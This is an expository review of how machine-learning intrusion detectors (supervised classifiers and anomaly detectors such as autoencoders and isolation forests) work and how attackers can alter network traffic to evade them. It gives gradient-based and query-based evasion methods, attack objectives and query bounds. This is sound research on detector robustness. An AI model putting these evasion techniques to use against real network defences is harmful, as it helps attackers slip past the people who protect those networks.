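# Adversarial robustness of anomaly detection and supervised classification in intrusion detection

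## How do the two kinds of intrusion detector work, and what does it mean to evade them?

An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a single computer for signs of attack and alerts the people who defend it. Host-based systems run on one machine and read its logs and system calls. Network-based systems, the subject here, read the traffic that passes a point such as a router, so they can cover many machines.

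Traditional network-based systems use signatures, which are rules that each describe the traces of a known attack. A matching signature identifies the attack and seldom raises a false alarm. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that signatures go out of date quickly and fail on attacks that nobody has yet described. Machine learning replaces the hand-written rules with a model trained on examples of traffic. The two main types are supervised classifiers and anomaly detectors. A supervised classifier is trained on traffic labelled benign or malicious and learns to tell the two apart. An anomaly detector is trained only on benign traffic and flags inputs that differ from what it learned.

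An attacker can try to evade either kind of detector by altering malicious traffic until the model no longer flags it. Which kind resists this better matters to anyone choosing between them. The published results are hard to interpret without knowing how each detector decides what to flag, where its alarm threshold is set, and how much the attacker could change.

Husák, Manoj and Kumar observe in *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection* that researchers often use the terms for the two kinds of detector interchangeably, although one has learned from attacks and the other from benign traffic. For example, the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes an attack on an "anomaly-based" system whose detectors were random forests, logistic regression and similar models. Those are supervised classifiers by the definitions above,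 which depend on a detector's training data rather than on what a paper calls it.

### From packets to rows of numbers

Traffic travels in packets, small bundles of data with a header that gives the sender, the receiver and some technical settings. Inspecting every packet is expensive on a fast link, so monitoring equipment usually groups packets into flows. A flow is the set of packets that two machines exchange in one conversation, and its record holds totals and averages. NetFlow and IPFIX are the usual formats for such records on high-speed networks, according to Husák and colleagues. The content of the messages is mostly out of reach, since encryption now hides it from a network monitor. What remains is the outward shape of the conversation, as in these two invented flows:

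| Flow | Duration (s) | Packets sent | Packets received | Bytes sent | Bytes received | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a web page | 2.0 | 14 | 18 | 1,900 | 21,100 | 11,500 |
| Password guess at a remote login | 3.0 | 20 | 22 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 2,200 |

Each row is one input to the detector, and each column is a feature. The last column is total bytes divided by duration, so slowing a conversation down changes at least two columns.

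Real systems use many more columns. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested both kinds of detector on flows with 82 numeric features, after removing addresses, port numbers and timestamps, which let a model memorise which machine carried out the attacks and when. Byte counts can run to millions while durations are often fractions of a second, so researchers commonly take logarithms and then standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each flow is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and a distance of 1 along any dimension means one standard deviation, whatever the original unit.

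### Supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier turns the row into a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the flow is to be malicious. Three designs are common in the intrusion detection literature.

A neural network passes the row through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Because the calculation is smooth, or nearly so, we can calculate how the output would respond to a slight change in each feature. These responses form the gradient with respect to the input. An attacker can use this gradient, just as training uses the gradient with respect to the weights.

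A random forest is a set of decision trees, each of which classifies a flow through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it lasted less than half a second. The algorithm trains each tree on a different random sample of the flows, considers a random subset of the features at each test, and averages the trees' verdicts. Boosting, whose best-known implementation is XGBoost, instead builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Zaro regards these two tree-based designs as the strongest option for tables of flow features. Their output changes only in jumps, when a feature crosses the threshold in one of the tests, so they have no useful gradient and an attacker must search for weaknesses by other means.

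### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector gives each input an anomaly score, and a higher score means the input departs further from the benign traffic used in training. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of the networks that run industrial equipment, lists autoencoders, isolation forests and one-class support vector machines among the usual models. Local outlier factor and Gaussian mixtures are older statistical methods that serve the same purpose. These methods measure how unusual a flow is in rather different ways.

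An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The first half compresses the row into a shorter code, and the second rebuilds the row from that code. In Zaro's version, 82 numbers pass through a bottleneck of 16. Training on benign flows makes the copies as accurate as the bottleneck allows, which pushes the network to exploit the regularities of benign traffic. The score is the squared reconstruction error,

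s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x is the input, x̂ the copy and i runs over the features. Suppose three standardised features are 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, and the copy gives 0.4, −0.8 and 0.5. The score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 2.25 = 2.30, nearly all of it from the third feature. The method assumes that the network will copy malicious flows badly. Nothing in the training guarantees this, since the network never meets a malicious flow.

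An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a flow from the rest. Each tree picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of it, and repeats until the flow stands alone. Unusual flows need few cuts. With h(x) the average number of cuts over all trees, and c(n) the average to expect in a sample of n flows, the score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

For samples of 256 flows, c(n) is about 10.2, so a flow isolated after an average of four cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes the expected 10.2 cuts scores 0.5.

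A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the benign training flows, with a setting that caps the share of them left outside. It relies on a kernel k(x, z), a function that measures how similar two flows are. The score is

s(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

where the xᵢ are training flows on or beyond the boundary, and training fixes the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. The score turns positive when x is not similar enough to those flows taken together.

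Local outlier factor takes the nearest benign neighbours of x, commonly 20 or so, and divides the average density of the data around them by the density around x. A score near 1 means that the data around x is about as dense as the data around its neighbours, and a score of 3 means that the data around the neighbours is about three times as dense. Because the comparison is local, a small distance from a tight cluster can produce a higher score than a large distance in a sparse region.

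A Gaussian mixture describes benign traffic as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ), where distribution j has weight πⱼ, centre μⱼ and spread Cⱼ. The score is s(x) = −log p(x), which is high wherever the fitted density of benign traffic is low.

These scores can rank the same flow differently, so a finding about one anomaly detector may not hold for another. For example, local outlier factor gives a high score to a flow in the gap between two clusters of benign traffic, but an autoencoder may reconstruct that flow well, and so give it a low score, if the flow combines patterns found in benign traffic.

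### Thresholds and false alerts

A detector raises an alert only when a score exceeds a threshold, called the operating point. Practitioners usually choose the threshold to give a target false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that the detector wrongly flags. For a rate of 1%, they hold out some benign flows from training, score them and place the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores. Zaro held out 20,000 benign flows, so 200 of them score above the threshold. This procedure needs no attacks and works the same way for a classifier's output as for an anomaly score, so the two kinds of detector can be compared at the same false-positive rate.

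The target holds only while benign traffic stays the same. On fresh benign flows drawn at random from the same recordings, Zaro's four supervised classifiers had false-positive rates of 0.97% to 1.04%. When Zaro set the thresholds on earlier traffic and tested three of the classifiers on later traffic from the same recordings, the rates rose to 1.4% to 1.6%.

Even with a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, most alerts are false when attacks are rare. If a network carries one million flows in a day and 100 are malicious, a 1% false-positive rate on the 999,900 benign flows gives about 10,000 false alerts. If the detector also catches 90 of the 100 attacks, fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

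Benchmarks tend to hide this. Zaro's test data contains 14,642 attacks and 40,000 benign flows, so roughly 27% of the flows are malicious. A classifier that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of the benign flows would produce 14,642 true alerts and 400 false ones, so about 97% of its alerts would be genuine. On the invented network, the same detector at the same threshold would produce 100 true alerts and 10,000 false ones.

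### Why deployment has been slow

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave the best-known explanation of why anomaly detection was still rarely used in practice after years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new, which is what researchers were using it for. They also pointed out that a poor product recommendation does a shop little harm, whereas each false alert takes an analyst's time and each missed attack may do serious damage. Benign traffic varies so much that unusual traffic is often harmless, and when an alert reports only a deviation, the analyst has to work out what it means.

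Husák and colleagues judged in 2024 that the situation seemed unchanged. They searched GitHub for projects that apply machine learning to intrusion detection and found that the vast majority could process only ready-made datasets, not live traffic. They add that commercial products that advertise machine learning mostly use it for anomaly detection and seldom to replace signatures.

Many security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, still rely on signatures. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, call the signature-based program Suricata the de facto standard for network intrusion detection. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 responses, 79% of centres used some AI or machine-learning tool, but only 36% had built one into a defined workflow. The question covered AI tools of every sort, so the figure is weak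 evidence of how many centres score their traffic for anomalies.

Anomaly detectors seem well suited to industrial networks, since machines that repeat the same process produce steady traffic. *Cyber security of OT networks* makes this case, but adds that false-positive rates are still hard to tune where the process changes often. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners in the field, where AI-based attack detection is still uncommon. The barriers to adoption included limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology.

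### Altering an attack to avoid detection

A detector gives each input x a score s(x) and flags x when s(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold. For a supervised classifier, the score is its estimate of how likely the flow is to be malicious. The inputs with s(x) ≤ τ form the detector's acceptance region, which it lets pass as benign. Evasion means moving a malicious input into that region.

The altered input is called an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction. For photographs, similarity means that a person still sees the same object. Altered network traffic must still carry out the attack, and similarity in the features is only a rough indication that it does. A feature-space attack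 edits the feature values directly, so it can produce values that no real traffic could have. It is therefore weaker evidence that a detector can be evaded than a traffic-space attack, which alters the traffic itself and computes the features from the result.

Researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to an input. The limit usually applies to each feature separately: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, where x′ is the altered flow. Because the features are log-transformed and standardised, the same ε allows different changes in their original values. In Zaro's data, a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker multiply or divide a typical feature by about 1.2, a budget of 0.2 by about 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 by about 5. Zaro treats the budget of 0.5 as a stress test and doubts that it represents a realistic attacker. The budget applied only to the 42 attacker-controllable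 features, those that the attacker's behaviour can change. An attacker decides what its machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine answers.

Two standard methods use the gradient to spend the budget well. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s(x))

The gradient ∇s(x) shows, for each feature, whether an increase would raise or lower the score. The method keeps only the sign and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that lowers the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

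xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇s(xₜ)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves any feature outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Papers on classifiers usually write both formulas with the loss in place of the score and a plus sign in place of the minus. For a two-class detector this has the same effect, because a lower malicious score means a higher loss on a malicious flow.

Both formulas require access to the model's gradient, which not every attacker has. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. This is seldom realistic, but it tests the worst case. In a query-based attack, a form of black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the scores or verdicts. A transferred attack doesn't require queries to the real detector. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples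 against it and sends them to the real detector, hoping that the two models have similar decision boundaries. Query-based attacks are harder on live networks because a detector does not normally report its verdict to the sender, but Alatwi and Morisset describe attackers who infer the verdict from whether a reply arrives.

The measured detection rate can depend heavily on which of these attacks is used. Zaro tested a small convolutional network, a neural network that slides short filters along the row of features, at ε = 0.5. The network flagged 99.9% of the unaltered attacks and 96.7% after random changes of the permitted size. It flagged 75.8% after PGD transferred from a substitute, 22.0% after white-box PGD and 18.7% after a query-based search. A test using only the transferred attack would have given a detection rate more than three times the rate under the white-box attack.

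Evasion happens at test time, after the model has been trained. Poisoning is a separate threat in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Anomaly detectors can be poisoned even by an attacker who has no access to the defender's files. If attack traffic is already flowing while the defender records "benign" traffic, the model may learn it as normal. NIST cites a demonstration of poisoning against traffic anomaly detection. Contaminated training data can make later evasion easier, but a test of evasion takes the trained model as given.

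### Measuring what survives

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a comparison of fifteen network intrusion detectors, defines robustness as the ability to maintain reliable detection under adversarial attack or other perturbation. The most direct measure is the detection rate on altered attacks, which is the share of them that a detector flags. The detector's threshold is set beforehand to give a stated false-positive rate.

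Many papers report AUROC instead, the chance that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one. Because AUROC doesn't measure performance at a single threshold, it can be high even when a detector misses most attacks at the threshold in use. In Zaro's tests, an isolation forest reached an AUROC of 0.88 on floods of traffic sent from many machines at once, but flagged almost none of them at a 1% false-positive rate. The floods scored as more anomalous than most benign traffic, but below the threshold set by the most anomalous 1% of it. Almost all of them would therefore evade the detector without the attacker changing anything.

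A low initial detection rate also makes it harder to describe how much detection an attack destroys. Let D(0) be the detection rate on unaltered attacks and D(ε) the rate after the attacker alters them within the budget. The ratio D(ε)/D(0) is the share of the original detections retained, provided that the alterations do not expose attacks the detector had missed before. D(ε) and this ratio can rank two detectors in opposite orders. A detector that falls from 99% to 60% retains 61% of its detections, and one that falls from 10% to 9% retains 90%. The second is more stable, but it misses 91% of altered attacks, compared with 40% for the first.

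Some detectors catch few attacks even before the attacks are altered. Against attacks at ε = 0.5, the detection rate of Zaro's isolation forest fell from 10.5% to 0.5% and that of the autoencoder from 4.6% to 2.9%, so the isolation forest kept about 5% of its detections and the autoencoder about 63%. These ratios are rough, because Zaro may not have averaged the rates over attack types in the same way before and after alteration. In absolute terms the two detectors differ little, since the isolation forest missed more than 99% of the altered attacks and the autoencoder about 97%.

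## Why might a model of normal traffic be harder to fool than a classifier?

Zaro's anomaly detectors missed nearly every altered attack, but there are serious reasons to expect a model of benign traffic to resist evasion better than a classifier does. The most intuitive reason is the shape of the acceptance region.

### Open and closed acceptance regions

A classifier labels every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. For example, flows could be plotted by two standardised features, packet size (x₁) and the gap between packets (x₂). Benign flows form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), with about 1% of them more than 3 units from the centre, and the known attacks cluster around (4, 4). A linear classifier might separate the two groups with the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 and accept everything below it. That region is unbounded, so it includes points such as (−50, −50),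 where no benign flow has ever appeared. An anomaly detector could instead draw a circle of radius 3 around the benign cloud and flag everything outside it.

Now suppose an attack works only if x₁ stays at 4, but the attacker can change x₂ freely. Lowering x₂ from 4 to −1 moves the attack below the line, so the classifier accepts it, although hardly any benign flow is that far from the centre. No value of x₂ brings the attack inside the circle, because every point with x₁ = 4 is at least 4 units from the centre.

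The advantage disappears if the attacker can change both features. The shortest route from (4, 4) is then 2.8 units to the line and 2.7 to the circle. A closed region therefore helps mainly when the attacker controls only some of the features, which is a realistic restriction for network traffic.

In *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023) turned this intuition into a measure called the closing number. They compared three building blocks for a detector. A half-space separator accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, as the line above does. An equality separator accepts a strip, which is everything within a set distance of a flat surface. A radial separator accepts everything near a central point. The closing number of each type is the smallest number of separators whose accepted areas overlap in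 a closed region. With n features, it is n + 1 for half-spaces, n for strips and 1 for radial separators. On the two-feature drawing, the regions are a triangle, a parallelogram and a circle.

Strips enclose a region whatever their directions, unless some of them line up, but half-spaces enclose one only if they face the right way. Three half-planes that each contain the benign data, but face in random directions, have only a one in four chance of enclosing it. Training does not choose directions at random, but it does not push an ordinary classifier to close its benign region on sides where the training data contains no attacks.

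Lau and colleagues showed the effect with 100 artificial points. They placed the benign points on a ring of radius 1, the training attacks on a ring of radius 2 and the test attacks on a ring of radius 0.5. A supervised classifier only has to learn an outer boundary to fit the training data, which leaves the test attacks on the benign side. The detectors were scored on average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks one class above the other. Random guessing would score 0.75, but boosted trees scored 0.55 and a supervised support vector machine scored 0.54. Local outlier factor, which never used the training attacks, and an equality separator both scored 1.00.

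The next experiment used NSL-KDD, a 2009 revision of a 1999 network intrusion benchmark. The supervised models trained on benign traffic and denial-of-service attacks. The test set also included three attack families held out of training. The table gives average precision for each family.

| Model | Denial of service (in training) | Probing | Privilege escalation | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
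| Random guess | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 |
| Supervised support vector machine | 0.959 | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.524 |
| Neural network, half-spaces | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.016 | 0.180 |
| Neural network, equality separators | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 |
| Neural network, radial separators | 0.356 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.228 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.779 | 0.827 | 0.405 | 0.760 |
| Isolation forest | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.089 | 0.392 |

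The one-class support vector machine did much better than the supervised neural networks on privilege escalation and remote access attacks, but worse on the attacks the networks had trained on. The geometric argument predicts this. But the radial network, which most easily forms a closed region, did no better than guessing because it failed to learn the task. Lau and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning from the training data and rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

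These results are limited evidence about evasion because the test attacks were new but unaltered, and a detector that flags an unfamiliar attack may still miss one that somebody has modified to evade it. They are also limited because the equality separator is itself a supervised classifier, trained on labelled attacks. Either kind of detector can therefore have a closed region, and training on benign traffic alone is only one way to get one.

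### Patterns that labels reward

Another argument for anomaly detectors comes from research on why image classifiers are easy to fool. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in input x. The pattern is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. Ilyas and colleagues called patterns that are useful but not robustly useful "non-robust features". A classifier trained for accuracy uses them because they help it predict the label.

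If every attack in the training data came from one tool that pauses slightly longer than usual between packets, a classifier could learn to rely on that pause. An attacker could then evade it by changing the delay, which has nothing to do with the attack itself. An anomaly detector isn't trained on attack labels, so nothing in its training would lead it to single out the pause.

Supervised detectors do pick up accidental patterns of this sort. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied 3.6 million flows from a test network of connected devices. The dataset's creators had recorded each type of attack in its own period. When Roy and Minu added raw timestamps to the features that describe a flow's behaviour, a boosted-tree classifier's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to benign and malicious traffic, rose from 92.6% to 99.3%. The model had partly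 learned when the attacks took place. Dropping the labels would not fix this, because the dedicated benign traffic was recorded first, and an anomaly detector given the same timestamps could flag later flows merely for being late.

Models trained without attack labels can also learn shortcuts. *Facade* (2024) describes an extreme case for an insider-threat detector that learns to distinguish natural pairs of a user's action and its context from artificially mixed pairs. A badly designed version can do this perfectly by checking whether the action and context belong to the same user, without learning anything about malicious behaviour.

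In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested the role of labels directly, again with images. They built training images that contained only the fragile patterns used by a supervised classifier. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, a supervised network trained on these images kept about 65% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary images. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, kept about 14%, measured by training a simple classifier on its internal features. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between models trained in different ways. Both results support the idea that fragile patterns are largely specific to the training task.

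In the same experiments, Li and colleagues found that the label-free models were largely non-robust to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which undercuts the conclusion that training without labels makes a model robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) offers a possible reason by distinguishing adversarial examples that exploit fragile but predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of model weights. Removing the labels may remove the first type, but any trained network can have the second. It is unclear how far these findings about images apply to tables of flow features.

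### Reconstruction error as a distance

A third reason applies to autoencoders. If the reconstruction error measures how far an input is from benign traffic, an attacker can lower the error only by making the attack more like benign traffic, which may stop the attack from working.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes a defence for image classifiers that assumes natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images, and that adversarial examples lie off it. Meng and Chen trained autoencoders only on unaltered images, used the reconstruction error to approximate each image's distance from the manifold, and rejected images that were too far away. A second component replaced each remaining image with its reconstruction before classification. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the defended classifier was more than 99% accurate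 against nine of the ten attacks tested when the attacker did not know the defence's parameters. Performance fell sharply when the attacker knew them.

The assumption can fail if the reconstruction error is low for traffic very unlike the benign data, or if an attacker can lower the error without making the attack much less effective.

### Low error far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can copy inputs perfectly that lie arbitrarily far from anything in its training data. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, whose layers are plain weighted sums. Training makes it project each input onto the directions in which the benign data varies most. If the columns of V are those directions, the copy is

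x̂ = VVᵀx

Any point x = Vc, for some code c, is reconstructed exactly, because VᵀV is the identity and so VVᵀVc = Vc. Its score is therefore zero, however large c is.

Suppose benign flows lie along the diagonal of a plot of bytes against packets because the two rise in step, and the autoencoder compresses each flow to one number. It reconstructs (3, 3) and (1000, 1000) exactly, but it reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0), with an error of 2. The detector therefore accepts an endless strip along the diagonal, the same shape that a single equality separator accepts. A large data theft that kept the usual ratio of bytes to packets could lie far along this strip and still receive a low score.

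Autoencoders used in practice are non-linear, but many behave linearly far from their training data. Their usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes a linear function. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on artificial two-feature data and found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside that data. Sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, mostly avoided this, but when the normal data formed two clusters, they produced a band of low reconstruction error between them.

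The problem also appeared with real images. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for an image that it copied well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, whereas the best-copied training image had an error of 8.47. Whether this happened in a given run depended on the digits and the random starting weights, and regions of low error could vanish after one pass through the training data and return after the next. A defender with only benign data for testing might therefore never notice these regions.

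Researchers call this over-generalisation and disagree about its cause. One explanation is that the network learns to copy its input to its output. Bouman and Heskes used a code of only two numbers to rule that out. Several groups have proposed changes to training to prevent over-generalisation, with mixed results.

Whether a region is closed therefore depends more on the model than on whether its training used labels. The answers below follow from how each score changes as an input keeps moving further away.

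| Detector | Score far from the training data | Acceptance region |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Keeps falling on the benign side | Open |
| Random forest | Stops changing beyond the outermost tests | Usually open, unless the training attacks surround the benign traffic |
| Gaussian mixture | Rises without limit | Closed |
| Local outlier factor | Rises without limit | Closed |
| One-class support vector machine with a radial kernel | Approaches ρ, which is above the threshold | Closed |
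| Isolation forest | Stops changing beyond the outermost cuts | Can be open, for example for a flow that is extreme in a single feature |
| ReLU autoencoder | Can stay low in some directions | Can be open |

### Lowering the score directly

Even where the reconstruction error does measure distance, an attacker can treat it as a quantity to minimise. The attacker's objective is

minimise ‖x′ − x̂′‖²
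subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for attacker-controllable features, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for the rest

where x̂′ is the autoencoder's copy of the altered flow x′. The attack evades detection once the error is no greater than τ. The gradient of the error is

∇s(x) = 2(I − J)ᵀ(x − x̂)

where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of derivatives that shows how each feature of the copy responds to each feature of the input. Training an autoencoder already requires these derivatives to exist almost everywhere, so an attacker with the model can calculate them. Gradient methods such as PGD then work as they do against a neural classifier.

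The diagonal example shows why this can be easy. The flow (3, 1) has the copy (2, 2) and a score of 2. The gradient is (2, −2), so lowering the first feature or raising the second reduces the score. An attacker who controls only the second feature can reduce the score to zero by raising that feature to 3. The learned relationship between bytes and packets constrains the attacker, but the attacker can also use it to work out which change is needed.

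Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, used this weakness against MagNet. Their attack minimised the sum of three terms: the size of the change, a penalty for failing to fool the classifier, and a penalty for every detector whose score exceeded its threshold:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_classifier(x′) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Dⱼ(x′) is the score from detector j, and c and d set the weight of the penalties. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders, without using the defender's parameters, and relied on the attacks transferring. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and on all images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With the defence, the average change to an image grew from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The autoencoders therefore made the attacker change the images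 by roughly a third to a half more, which is far less protection than Meng and Chen's results had suggested.

Tests that reuse attacks designed against a different target can miss how an attacker would adapt to the detector. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in poisoning attacks. When attack points were chosen only to do the most damage to a model, a simple outlier check caught them. Adding a penalty for being an outlier to the attacker's objective let the attacker give up some damage to make the points harder to detect. By the same reasoning, an anomaly detector that catches adversarial examples made to fool a classifier has not yet been tested against an attacker who took its score into account.

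### How many queries would an attacker need?

An attacker without access to the model can't compute its gradient and must learn from which inputs the detector flags. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) proved how many queries this takes when either the set of inputs the detector accepts or the set it flags is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a circle but not a crescent. The result covers linear classifiers, as well as anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around the benign data or threshold a single bell-shaped distribution.

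The theorems assume a fixed detector that always gives the same output for the same input. The attacker knows the features, can submit any point in the feature space and sees each verdict. Starting with one accepted input and one flagged attack, the attacker tries to find an accepted input whose distance from that attack is within a chosen factor of the minimum. The number of queries needed depends on the number of features, D, and on how the attacker measures distance.

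When the flagged region is convex and distance is the sum of the changes to all features, the number of queries an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, D. Each query is informative because, in a convex region, a detector that flags a set of points must also flag everything between them. For example, if an attacker facing Zaro's 82 features wants to evade detection with a total change within 10% of the minimum, and the initial upper and lower bounds on that minimum differ by a factor of 100, the simplest method needs at most 984 queries.

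A simple closed anomaly detector has a convex acceptance region. Nelson and colleagues give a randomised method for evading such a detector, and the number of queries it needs grows as D⁵, where D is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 82 features, D⁵ is about 3.7 billion. Polynomial growth counts as efficient in theory, but no attacker could send that many queries unnoticed. This is some evidence that closed regions are harder to evade, but it applies only to this method, and a better one may exist.

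Which kind of detector is harder to attack with queries depends on how distance is measured. For straight-line distance, the D⁵ method still works on a convex acceptance region, but if the flagged region is convex, any method can need exponentially many queries in the worst case, more than 10³⁰ in the example above. An exponential lower bound also holds when the attacker tries to limit the largest change to any one feature, which is how most intrusion studies define the perturbation budget.

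Deep detectors fall outside these theorems because neither the region they accept nor the region they reject has to be convex. An autoencoder may accept two separate clusters of benign traffic and a stray area far from both. The theorems then no longer guarantee that an attacker will succeed within a set number of queries, but they don't guarantee safety either. Nelson and colleagues also point out that real attackers may see verdicts only partly or with errors, and must send real objects rather than points in feature space. Finding traffic that produces a desired set of feature values is generally difficult.

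### Attacks that already look benign

A model of normal traffic gives no protection against an attack that already falls inside its acceptance region. Meng and Chen excluded such cases by defining adversarial examples as inputs that don't occur naturally. That is reasonable for images, where a natural photograph that fools the classifier is an ordinary error, but in intrusion detection the attacker wants harmful traffic that looks natural.

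Roy and Minu's data contains two likely examples. The first is DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through ordinary-looking requests to the internet's address system. All four of their supervised classifiers detected none of it from flow behaviour alone. Detection rose to 28% when ports and application details were added. The second is interception, in which the attacker relays other machines' traffic. The classifiers caught only about 36% of these flows, many of which were the victims' own communications.

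The features may still hold some information about beaconing, despite this result. Beaconing accounted for only 1,611 of the 3.6 million flows, and a classifier can miss an attack this rare at its default threshold even if its scores separate the attack slightly from benign traffic. But these classifiers were trained on labelled examples and still failed, so a model of benign traffic that uses the same features is unlikely to do much better. Drawing its boundary more tightly around the benign data would flag benign flows along with the attack.

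## How does the separation between benign and malicious traffic limit robustness?

An attack that is merely close to benign traffic is almost as hard to stop as one that already looks benign, because a small change can make up the difference. The separation between the classes is the smallest distance between an input of one class and an input of the other:

separation = min dist(x, z), over all benign x and all malicious z

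The distance between two flows must be measured in the same way as the attacker's budget. If the budget limits the change to each feature, the distance is the largest difference in any single feature. If it limits the total length of the change, the distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

### What separation makes possible

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that labels every input correctly and still does so after any change smaller than r. Their classifier gives each input the label of the nearer class. With B the set of all possible benign inputs and M the set of all possible malicious ones, the score is

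f(x) = [dist(x, B) − dist(x, M)] / 2r

and the classifier flags x when f(x) is positive. A malicious input is at distance zero from M and at least 2r from B, so its score is at least 1. A change of length δ alters each of the two distances by at most δ, and therefore alters the score by at most δ/r. The score stays positive as long as δ is below r. For example, if the classes are 2 apart and an attacker moves a malicious flow by 0.9, the flow is still at least 1.1 from anything benign.

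The theorem allows for changes to inputs of both classes, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection alters only the malicious ones. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson et al., 2023) argues that many real attacks are one-sided in this way. This helps the defender, because a detector could flag everything outside B, and an attacker would then need a change of at least 2r to evade it.

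This last detector uses no labelled attacks and is an anomaly detector with a perfect model of benign traffic, so wide separation does not in itself favour either kind of detector.

### Why training may not find the robust classifier

Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four image datasets and found it larger than the theorem requires. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual perturbation budget is 0.031, so a perfectly robust classifier of these images exists. The networks they trained were much less robust. An ordinary network classified 93.8% of the test images correctly, but none of them after a PGD attack. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs, raised accuracy under attack to 43.5%. Combining another robust training method with dropout (switching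 off random units during training) gave their best result, 52.3%.

The adversarially trained network failed mostly because its robustness did not generalise. It withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images, more than twice the share for new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

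One reason is that the classifier in the theorem measures distances to every possible benign and malicious input, whereas training uses only a sample. Ordinary training also rewards a correct label on each training input but not distance from the boundary, so a boundary can pass very close to the training data and still have no training error.

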